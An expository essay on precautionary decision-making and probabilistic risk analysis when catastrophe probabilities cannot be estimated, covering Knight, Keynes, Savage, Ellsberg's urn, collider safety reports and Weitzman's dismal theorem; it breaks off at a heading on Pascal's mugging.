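# Precaution and Probabilistic Risk Analysis When the Chance of a Catastrophe Cannot Be Estimated

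## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Risk analysis is a set of methods for deciding how much to spend, or how much to give up, to avoid a harm. Engineers, insurers and regulators multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and compare the result with the cost of preventing it. This works well for road accidents and house fires, because analysts can estimate the probabilities from long records. Some possible catastrophes have no record, and economists, philosophers and lawyers have argued for about a century over whether to assign them a rough probability and calculate anyway, or to reason in some other way, for instance from the worst that could happen.

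The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) describes a decision of this kind in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. An official must allow or forbid a new technology that would bring benefits of $900 million. The technology might also cause many kinds of exceptionally serious harm, and nobody can put a probability on any of them.

Precaution means acting against a serious threat before there is scientific proof of it, and the precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require such action. A precaution may be a ban, a delay or a safety requirement, and it nearly always has a drawback, even if only the loss of some benefits.

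### What the calculation needs

An official with probabilities in hand would normally compute the expected value of each option: the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an act has n possible outcomes, with values v₁ to vₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The values can be money, lives, or utility, which is a number for how good the chooser considers an outcome.

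Suppose, for simplicity, that the technology can go wrong in only one way, causing $100 billion in damage. Forbidding it has a value of zero. Allowing it brings a guaranteed $900 million, minus an expected loss of $100 billion times p, the probability of the disaster. If p is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 million, and allowing the technology has an expected value of $800 million. If p is 1 in 50, the expected loss is $2 billion, and the expected value is -$1.1 billion. Allowing the technology is better than forbidding it only if p is below 0.9 percent, so an official who cannot tell whether p is above or below that figure cannot use this calculation to decide.

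### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) came to this problem by asking why competition does not eliminate profit. He argued that chance alone could not explain why profit persists, because businesses can turn chance into an ordinary cost. A champagne maker loses some bottles to bursting, but the proportion is steady, so the maker adds the loss to the price, like the cost of labor. Fire insurance works the same way on a larger scale. No owner knows whether a particular building will burn, but a company that insures thousands of buildings knows fairly well how many will.

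Knight distinguished three ways people judge a probability. They can calculate the odds for a perfect die without throwing it. To judge the chance of a fire, they must count past cases. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory can do neither, because his situation is "so entirely unique" that he cannot find enough others like it. He makes an estimate and then estimates how far to trust it. Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest.

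Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. Nothing in experience is absolutely unique, he wrote, and anyone who accepts a loose enough likeness can always put together a class of similar cases. A manufacturer considering a factory extension could count how many past extensions succeeded and failed, but might learn little from the count about his own factory. The same doubt applies to precedents for a new technology.

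John Maynard Keynes reached a similar conclusion through logic. He took a probability to be the degree of belief that a body of evidence makes rational, and he denied that every such degree has a number. He wrote of the view that probability is measurable, "I shall have to limit, not extend, the popular doctrine" (*The Measurement of Probabilities*, a chapter of his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*). The philosopher C. D. Broad (1922) explained in a review of the book that, on Keynes's account, probabilities fall into separate series, and people can directly compare only those in the same series. For example, someone may be sure that rain is more likely than snow tomorrow but have no idea how to rank either against the chance that a peace treaty will hold. Where two series cross, the probability they share allows an indirect comparison. Even within a single series, there is no guarantee that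 the probabilities can be given a consistent set of numbers.

Frank Ramsey (1922), then a Cambridge undergraduate, thought that Keynes had exaggerated the difficulty. Keynes assumed that some probability relation holds between any two self-consistent propositions, even "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". No sensible number can be given for such pairs, but they are poor evidence about the cases people actually have to decide. A more sympathetic reading of Keynes has lasted better. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, argues that Keynes's non-numerical probabilities let one treat people as if they held probability intervals, such as "between 10 and 20 percent", instead of single figures.

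The best-known statement of the problem is in Keynes (1937), *The General Theory of Employment*, though Sunstein's paper dates it to 1921. Keynes considered roulette, life expectancy and the weather at most moderately uncertain. He wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention. People still act as if they had added up every advantage and disadvantage, each weighted by its probability. According to Keynes, they do so by assuming that the future will resemble the present, taking current prices to contain a correct forecast, and copying one another.

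He thought these devices were flimsy and could suddenly collapse. Sunstein finds that people still use all of them. They infer that artificial intelligence will do no horrific harm because earlier technologies did none, estimate climate risk from flood-insurance premiums, and ask what most people think the chance of a pandemic is.

### Four states of knowledge

Knight's word "uncertainty" has since covered several different conditions. Sunstein separates them by what the chooser knows.

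| Term | What the chooser knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (in the narrow sense) | The possible outcomes, and their probabilities or good estimates of them | An activity kills 1 participant in 100,000 |
| Bounded uncertainty | The possible outcomes, and a range in which a probability lies, but nothing more about it | The chance of catastrophe is above 1 percent and below 10 percent |
| Knightian uncertainty | The possible outcomes, but no probabilities for them | The $900 million technology |
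| Ignorance | Not even the possible outcomes | A new substance does a kind of harm that nobody has imagined |

Other writers say "ambiguity" or "deep uncertainty" for roughly the middle two rows, and some let "Knightian uncertainty" take in ignorance as well.

Bounded uncertainty differs only by degree from risk and from full uncertainty. A chooser who knows that a probability lies between 1.99 and 2 percent is practically facing a risk, while bounds of 1 and 99 percent are of little use. A problem can also change category over time, as research turns ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into risk. This is a reason to wait, and American guidance to regulators long listed deferral among the options when data are short. But delay has drawbacks too, and Sunstein points out that an agency without enough information to decide will usually not have enough to work out whether waiting is worthwhile.

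### Why a probability may be missing

The simplest reason the chance of an event cannot be estimated is that the event is new or will happen only once, so there is no record of similar cases. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on legal decisions under deep uncertainty, Weisbach (2015) gives the example of global warming. People have never lived at some of the temperatures they may face, so there is little evidence about how much harm the heat would do or how well they would adapt.

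A second difficulty is that an analyst may understand each part of a system and still be unable to predict how the parts will interact. To put a price on a ton of carbon dioxide, officials must forecast emissions over hundreds of years, feed the forecast into a climate model, and estimate the social damage from the resulting temperatures. Errors in each step carry over into the next. Weisbach calls the final number little more than a guess, but agencies still have to use it.

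An outcome may also have too many causes to list. Sunstein gives the example of a music company with a catchy song by an unknown singer. The song's success will depend on who happens to hear it early and whom they tell. Executives can give odds, but it is hard to see what those odds would be based on.

A probability can also be missing because it would be too expensive to estimate. Nobody knows how harmful arsenic is at very low doses, because a study that could settle the question would need an impractically large sample. This reason is more mundane than the others, but it still leaves a regulator to set a limit for arsenic in drinking water without knowing the probability of harm.

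### The case that a probability is always there

Keynes noticed that people act as if they had done the calculation, and he treated this as a way of saving face. Ramsey, in an essay of 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), built a theory on this behavior. They proposed to measure a belief by the bets a person would take. Suppose the official can choose between a prize if the technology causes a disaster within ten years and the same prize if someone draws one of five winning tickets out of 1,000. If she has no preference, her subjective probability of a disaster is 0.5 percent, even if she had no figure in mind beforehand.

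Savage proved that the method works for anyone whose choices hang together in a certain way. Compressed from his seven axioms, the argument runs:

1. Of any two acts, a person prefers one or is indifferent, and her preferences form a ranking. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
2. If two acts would have the same result should some event occur, that shared result makes no difference to her choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
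3. If she would sooner stake a prize on one event than on another, she thinks the first event more likely. Her choice does not depend on how large the prize is, and the prize is worth the same to her whatever happens.
4. She can compare any event with a draw from a lottery of as many tickets as the comparison needs.
5. It follows that one set of probabilities, and only one, fits her choices, and that she chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility with those probabilities.
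6. A reasonable person, on reflection, wants her choices to satisfy premises 1 to 4. So a reasonable person acts as if on a probability for every event.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Savage's illustration makes seem uncontroversial. In Weisbach's retelling, a man is thinking of buying a property and worries about the next presidential election. He finds that he would buy if the Democrat wins and also if the Republican wins, so he should buy now, without waiting for the result.

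If the argument is sound, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty serves no purpose. Milton Friedman drew that conclusion in 1976, in a passage that Sunstein quotes: "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event." The economists Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley went further and called the distinction sterile. They argued that nobody ever knows an objective probability, so every decision, even a bet at roulette, rests on degrees of belief.

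Even Knight conceded something to this side. He wrote that if a man knows an urn holds red and black balls but knows nothing about how many there are of each, and he has to bet, he must in practice act as if the chances were equal.

The official is in much the same position, because she must either allow the technology or forbid it. If she values every dollar equally, allowing it means acting as if the chance of the $100 billion disaster were below 0.9 percent, and forbidding it means acting as if the chance were higher. This is true even if she declines to name a figure. A defender of Savage will say that she may as well name it, so that others can inspect it and compare it with her other decisions. An agency that bans one product and licenses another with the same stakes and evidence would need to explain the difference.

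Premise 3 is the weakest premise when the argument is applied to catastrophes. A prize may be worth much less to someone who has just lived through a disaster, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. This makes the beliefs harder to measure but does not show that they are absent.

### Elster on numbers that people can elicit

The social theorist Jon Elster accepted in 1983 that people can always be made to give a probability, but denied that the number is always fit to act on. In his example, which Sunstein repeats, someone asks a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The political scientist can give a number, but Elster asked whether anyone would contemplate acting on it.

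The objection is to how people use Savage's theorem, not to the theorem itself. The theorem derives probabilities from a person's choices, but someone who does not yet know what to choose needs probabilities that already have some support. If the official allows the technology on a whim, an observer can still deduce that she acted as if p were under 0.9 percent, but that gives her no reason for allowing it.

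Sunstein illustrates the point with his two Labradors, who make decisions every day about cars, strangers and mysterious noises. One could infer subjective probabilities from the dogs' behavior too, but it would not follow that they never face uncertainty. This is a fair objection to Friedman's "as if" argument. It is less effective against Savage, who offered his axioms as maxims that a person, unlike a dog, could think over and would then wish to obey.

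The two sides still disagree about what a probability is for. Savage's followers use it to keep a person's choices consistent, so they can accept a number with little evidence behind it. Elster and Sunstein want it to justify a choice to other people, which requires evidence. Sunstein asks whether the chance that artificial intelligence will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. Someone who defines probability as a frequency in repeated trials cannot answer. Sunstein objects that a Bayesian, who defines it as a degree of belief, can give any of the four answers and still be consistent.

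### Ellsberg's urn

The argument so far has not refuted premises 1 to 4. Daniel Ellsberg attacked them directly in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) by pointing to choices that many reasonable people make and are willing to defend.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A person can win $100 by betting correctly on the color of one ball drawn at random. She first chooses between betting on red and betting on black, and then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow".

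| Bet | Red is drawn | Black is drawn | Yellow is drawn | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

The most common answers are red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Both bets are attractive because the chooser knows her chance of winning. But no set of probabilities is consistent with both answers. If she prefers the bet on red to the bet on black, then her probability of red, r, is greater than her probability of black, b. If she prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then b + y is greater than r + y, where y is her probability of yellow. Subtracting y from both sides gives b greater than r, which contradicts the first inequality.

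She has broken the second premise. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay $100. Under the sure-thing principle, the payoff for yellow should therefore not affect the choice within either pair, and anyone who bets on red in the first should bet on "red or yellow" in the second.

Her behavior is still orderly, and Ellsberg gave a rule that produces it. For each bet, she makes a best estimate of the probabilities and finds the least favorable ones the evidence allows. She then averages the bet's value under the two, weighting the best estimate by her confidence in it. Suppose she guesses that there are 30 black and 30 yellow balls and gives this guess a weight of one half. The bet on red is worth $33 to her on any assumption. The bet on black is worth $33 on her estimate and nothing in the worst case, so she values it at about $17. Similarly,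 she values "red or yellow" at $50 and "black or yellow" at $67. She therefore chooses red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second, which are the bets with known chances. Her procedure resembles that of Knight's manufacturer, who estimates an outcome and then estimates how good his estimate is.

One answer from Savage's defenders is that the chooser has made a mistake, much as people do with optical illusions, and will correct it once someone explains the sure-thing principle. Some of the people Ellsberg tested did want to correct their choices. Others kept their choices after reflection, and in a passage that Weisbach quotes, Ellsberg reported that Savage himself was among them when last tested. This is awkward for a theory whose authority rests on what people accept after reflection, but it does not refute the theory, since Savage's axioms could be right even if he chose wrongly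 in the urn problem.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, had a better reply, which uses a coin. In plan A, the chooser tosses a fair coin and bets on red if it lands heads or on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. In plan B, she bets on black if it lands heads or on "red or yellow" if it lands tails. Someone with the common preferences likes plan A's bet better however the coin falls, so it seems that she should prefer plan A. But plan A wins only on heads if the ball is red, and only on tails if it is black or yellow. Plan B also wins on exactly one side of the coin for every color. Both plans therefore offer an even chance of $100 whatever the urn contains, so she has a firm preference between two equivalent plans. Ellsberg objected that the coin creates a new problem, in which the unknown proportion no longer matters. That is true, but he still has to explain why she should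 care about the proportion before the toss.

She may also suspect that the experimenter stocks the urn after hearing her bet. In that case, "black" is a different event in each choice, and there is no contradiction.

The evidence that people avoid unknown odds is weaker than the fame of Ellsberg's example suggests. Weisbach reports economist Stefan Trautmann's review of fifty years of experiments. Many laboratories have reproduced Ellsberg's result, but when experimenters gave the same people two versions of the test, only about 12 percent avoided unknown odds in both, and more than 60 percent answered almost at random. The aversion vanished when subjects had no reason to fear others' judgment. For unlikely events and for losses, people sometimes preferred the unknown odds. Catastrophes are both, so Ellsberg's urn experiment is a poor guide to how people feel about them.

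Weisbach also questions whether citizens who dislike unknown odds would want their government to share that dislike. Consider a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent. One bet costs $50 and pays $110 on heads, and another costs $50 and pays $110 on tails. An official who judges each bet by its least favorable probability expects to lose $6 on either one and rejects both. Buying both would cost $100 and pay $110 whichever way the coin lands.

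The claim that everyone has a probability for everything still fails, because Ellsberg found some thoughtful people whose settled choices fit no probabilities. Its defenders can maintain that such people would do better to change their choices, and Raiffa's coin is a serious reason for thinking so.

### How rare the pure case is

Sunstein defends Knight but concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare". Regulators have records of repeated cases for food safety, workplace safety and air pollution. Where they lack such records, they can often still give a range. He suggests, for example, that they might put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from a pandemic or from climate change between 2 and 30 percent. He adds that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them.

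How much the concession matters depends on where the range falls. Take the $900 million technology again, with its possible loss of $100 billion. If the probability of disaster lies between 1 and 5 percent, forbidding the technology has the higher expected value throughout the range, so the official doesn't need an exact figure. If it lies between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, allowing the technology has the higher expected value throughout, so she should allow it. But a range from 0.1 to 5 percent includes the turning point of 0.9 percent. If she is willing to treat the two ends as equally likely, she gets a single figure of 2.55 percent and forbids the technology. If she sees no ground for that weighting or any other, she can't use the formula to decide.

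## How expected-value analysis handles rare catastrophes

The 0.9 percent turning point for the $900 million technology is a breakeven probability, which is the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost.

### Breakeven analysis

Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion a year and halves the yearly chance, p, of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p times $100 trillion a year. With it, the expected loss is half as much, so the precaution saves p times $50 trillion. It pays for itself if

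p × $50 trillion > $10 billion

which is true when p is above 0.0002, or 0.02 percent a year.

The official now has to judge only whether the chance is greater than 1 in 5,000. Experts whose estimates range from 0.1 to 5 percent differ by a factor of 50, but all their estimates exceed this threshold, so they should all buy the precaution. An expert who puts the chance at one in a million should refuse it, and her estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 200 to change that decision.

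The method still requires estimates of how well the precaution works and how large the loss would be. If the precaution removes a twentieth of the risk instead of half, the breakeven probability rises to 0.2 percent, and with an untested precaution nobody may know which fraction is closer. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and the official values each life at $10 million, the loss is $80,000 trillion and the breakeven probability falls to 1 in 4 million, so the expert with the one-in-a-million estimate should buy the precaution after all.

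Rough inputs like these are normal in risk management. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment in public debate, cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials to support them. The paper argues that doing nothing is also a choice, so decision-makers have to work with whatever imprecise and contested probabilities experts can offer.

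That defense works well when experts can estimate a probability to within a factor of ten or so and the breakeven point lies well outside their range. It helps less when the stakes are so high that the breakeven point is one in many millions. Scientists sometimes publish even lower estimates, but readers then have to ask how much to trust them.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe only if the report's analysis is correct, and the analysis may contain a mistake.

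Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Either X happens and the argument is sound, or X happens and it is not, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X if A is true, this gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

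The report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so calculating the first more accurately would barely change the total. Declaring the catastrophe impossible sets the first term to zero but leaves the second unchanged.

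The correction for error matters only for very small probabilities. If a report gives a 10 percent chance of harm, a similar correction might raise it to 10.001 percent, a negligible change. In general, an unknown error could mean that the true probability is lower as easily as higher, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher.

Retraction rates offer a rough check on the guess that the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals, which retract about 6 papers in 100,000. The study used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may be more careful than biomedical researchers, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

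Some errors are slips in calculation. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. In other cases the calculation is right but the model leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. Sometimes the underlying theory is inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

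P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is the hardest number in the formula to defend, and the total depends heavily on it.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Total, if the report says one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |

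In the last row, the correction only doubles the report's figure. A flaw in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, and an official might reasonably think that most flaws would leave the catastrophe as unlikely as before. But she would need a separate reason for thinking so, because the report's own argument is assumed to be flawed in this case. The formula therefore still requires a probability that the report cannot supply. It is useful anyway, since she may find it easier to judge how often experts make mistakes than to judge the chance of an event that has never happened.

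Two independent safety arguments are much better than one, because both would have to fail. The method can raise the estimate substantially even if it is probably wrong. If there is a 90 percent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and reports should be taken at face value, the weighted average of the two answers is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### The collider safety reports

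Physicists had to make this kind of judgment in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together. The main worry was the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If such a lump were stable and negatively charged, it might attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and grow until it had consumed the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek had said in print that this was "not plausible". According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), his remark prompted a surge of media inquiries.

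Wilczek then joined the group that examined the danger for the laboratory. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues gave theoretical and empirical arguments for safety. In theory, a disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk and if small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, could be made in a collider, and carried a negative charge. Experts thought each of these conditions unlikely. The empirical argument was that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years, causing about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei, without turning it into strange matter.

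A separate group of physicists used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. They called this bound safe and stringent. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003) disputed both descriptions in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. With 6 billion people alive, a chance of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious of the bounds that Jaffe and colleagues derived from the Moon, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths.

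Some of the physicists' reassurances were plainly mistaken. The group that studied exploding stars wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their bound of 2 in a billion a year allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a risk bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it. In the revised version, they declined to say what probability would be acceptable and relied on the theoretical arguments.

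Kent distinguished a bound from an estimate. The Moon's survival shows that the risk is no higher than a certain figure, but the risk could still be zero. He did not expect 120 people to die. He held that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were exactly that high. Physicists who trust the theoretical arguments do not need to pass this worst-case test. Kent challenged only the claim that the bounds were enough without those arguments.

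To work out how low the bound would have to be, Kent started from a British standard for nuclear waste, which rules out any chance above one in a million a year of killing about five people. Scaled up to the whole population, this gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, or 1 in 10²² if future generations count too. He admitted that this leaves out the benefits of the experiment, which might include discoveries that save lives. Some people at the laboratories favored a looser standard, which would accept a new risk if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent saw no reason to accept an avoidable risk just because a larger one can't be avoided.

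Physicists had set such a limit once before. During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no basis for calculating such a figure in the technical analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up.

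The later history of the collider arguments supports a fairly high value for P(not A). The calculation from exploding stars had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. Only people on a surviving planet could examine the evidence, so they would see that their planet had survived whether such disasters were rare or common. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and calculated a risk below 1 in 10¹² a year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* reports a fundamental error in that correction, and Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent among others for finding loopholes in their first version. Kent had himself doubled the Brookhaven group's most cautious bound by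 mistake, and he did not correct the mistake until 2015.

The Large Hadron Collider, or LHC, at the European laboratory CERN raised the same issue in 2008, this time mostly over black holes. For RHIC, the Brookhaven group had calculated that gravity would be far too weak to produce one. By 2008, theories with extra dimensions of space allowed that the LHC might. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, therefore built their case in layers:

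- Any microscopic black hole should evaporate at once, by a process that Stephen Hawking predicted and that most physicists accept, though no experiment has detected it.
- If black holes did not evaporate, cosmic rays would have been making them throughout the Earth's history. Cosmic rays have already performed the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs on the Earth.
- Black holes from cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while slower ones from the LHC stayed behind. But electrically charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and neutral ones would have stopped inside very dense stars, which still exist.

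Physicists who assessed the risk of a black-hole disaster concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that they never published a probability, though Michelangelo Mangano, a member of the safety group, gave a figure of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ when speaking at Oxford. No human argument is that reliable, so the figure shows only that the risk is negligible if the safety argument is sound.

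Ord and colleagues praised the layers but did not think they settled the matter. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety case is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, P(X|not A)P(not A), must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If only one in 10,000 safety cases of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They saw no basis for a figure that low without further argument.

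The Brookhaven physicists had already given the best reply to this objection. They wrote that the assumptions that would defeat the cosmic-ray evidence do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely, and that "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". The several theoretical reasons for safety would also have to fail together. This is a fairly good argument for a low P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, because a typical mistake in a paper about cosmic rays has no effect on whether strangelets exist. It is weaker against a deep error in physics, which could undermine several of the reasons for safety at once. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent noted that scientists normally dismiss an idea with a 1 percent chance of being right, but he thought that even a one-in-a-million chance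 of error is alarmingly high when the issue is the end of the world.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

A strangelet disaster either happens or does not, but other harms come in degrees, so an analyst needs a probability for every level of damage, including levels nobody has ever observed. The shape of the distribution at the most severe levels can affect the expected value more than the entire middle of the distribution.

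Suppose a hazard has a series of possible outcomes, each ten times as damaging as the one before. If each outcome is also 100 times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. The second distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as the damage increases.

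The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ordinary statistical caution produces fat tails. He averaged 22 studies of how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, then allowed for extra gases that the warming would release. He estimated a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and climate scientists have since narrowed the range, but his theorem does not depend on them.

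1. Let C be people's consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting the damage from climate change, with today's consumption equal to 1. Let Y be the logarithm of C, so that a disaster is a large negative value of Y.
2. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to the poor than to the rich. In Weitzman's model its value is C to the power −η, where η (eta) measures aversion to risk and is perhaps 2. At a tenth of today's consumption, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is today, and at a hundredth, 10,000 times. In terms of Y, the value is e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls.
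3. To find what people today should give up to guarantee one more unit in the future, take the average of e^(−ηY) over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and discount it for time.
4. If Y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, this average is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2). It is finite because a normal curve falls toward zero even faster than e^(−ηY) rises.
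5. Nobody knows s, however. People have to infer it from a limited number of observations, n, together with whatever they believed beforehand, whose strength Weitzman calls k. They must therefore average over many bell curves, some narrow and some wide. Far from the center, the wide curves supply nearly all the probability. The result is a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks only like a power of Y, with an exponent of about n + k.
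6. An exponential eventually outgrows any power. However many observations people have, the average in step 3 is infinite.

A normal curve and a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same scale look almost the same near the middle. Under the normal curve, an outcome five standard deviations below the mean has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. Under the Student-t distribution, the same outcome has a chance of about 1 in 3,700. More data make the Student-t tail thinner, but extreme events are rare, so the data contain few or none of them.

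Weitzman did not take an infinite answer literally, since it would oblige people to give up almost everything they have to make the future slightly safer. He set a minimum level of consumption, D, below which society does not survive, and tied it to λ (lambda), the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. For an individual's life, studies suggest a λ of about 100, meaning a person would want an extra 1 percent of a year's consumption to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. For civilization λ should be much larger, but nobody knows how much larger.

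The floor makes the answer finite. If η is 2, D equals 1/(1 + λ), so the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption when λ is 100 and about 0.1 percent when λ is 1,000. As λ grows without limit, so does the amount people should give up for a safer future, whatever the values of n and k. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

Weitzman supposed a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life, and asked what share of its consumption a society should give up to remove the danger. If η is 2, the share is 0.005λ/(1 + 0.005λ).

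| λ | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33 percent |
| 1,000 (Weitzman's example) | 83 percent |
| 10,000 | 98 percent |

The probability is the same in every row. The answer depends on how much civilization is worth compared with consumption, and no market or survey can establish that to within a factor of ten.

Weitzman also concluded that when a loss has no limit, a person who simply maximizes expected utility will be much more averse to an unknown spread than to a known one. She can therefore prefer known odds, as Ellsberg's chooser does, without any special dislike of unknown ones.

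### Nordhaus's reply and Weitzman's later work

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, William Nordhaus (2009) accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but denied that the theorem applied widely. In a draft the following year, Nordhaus (2010) wrote that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk.

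The first condition is in step 2, which assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that value has a ceiling, the average is finite even with a fat tail. The second is in step 5, which assumes that people can never come close to ruling out an enormous spread. Sometimes they can, because they know of a physical limit or have a long record. Weitzman conceded that a strong enough prior belief against very large spreads makes the average finite. He listed asteroids, pandemics, strangelets and "runaway computer systems" among the other possible catastrophes, but thought that few were as worrying as climate change. Astronomers know enough about past collisions to put the chance of a large asteroid strike over two centuries at about a ten-thousandth of his estimate for extreme warming. With genetically modified crops, he thought it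 reassuring that countless combinations of genes had already arisen in nature.

Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from special assumptions. But an economist who removes it by setting a ceiling or cutting off the tail still has to say where, and the table shows that this choice can determine the policy. Weitzman complained that in most climate economics, modelers made such a choice without defending it. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities.

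One of those ideas does not depend on infinity. Weitzman (2012), in *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*, considered an analyst who does not know how quickly a tail thins out. Suppose she gives equal credence to two views. On the first, the chance of exceeding a given level of warming falls tenfold with each further degree. On the second, it halves. After five degrees, the first view gives a chance of 1 in 100,000 and the second a chance of 1 in 32. The average is about 1 in 64, and practically all of it comes from the second view. Even if she had given the second view only 1 percent credence, it would still account for about 97 percent of the combined chance.

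The further into the tail an analyst looks, the more she should reason as if the fatter tail were the true one. The formula for model error works the same way, because the pessimistic possibility supplies nearly all of the probability of catastrophe even though it is unlikely to be correct. Both results require her to say how much credence each view deserves, but not to be a pessimist. Someone who thinks the evidence supports no such weights will not accept the average.

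### Pascal's mugging

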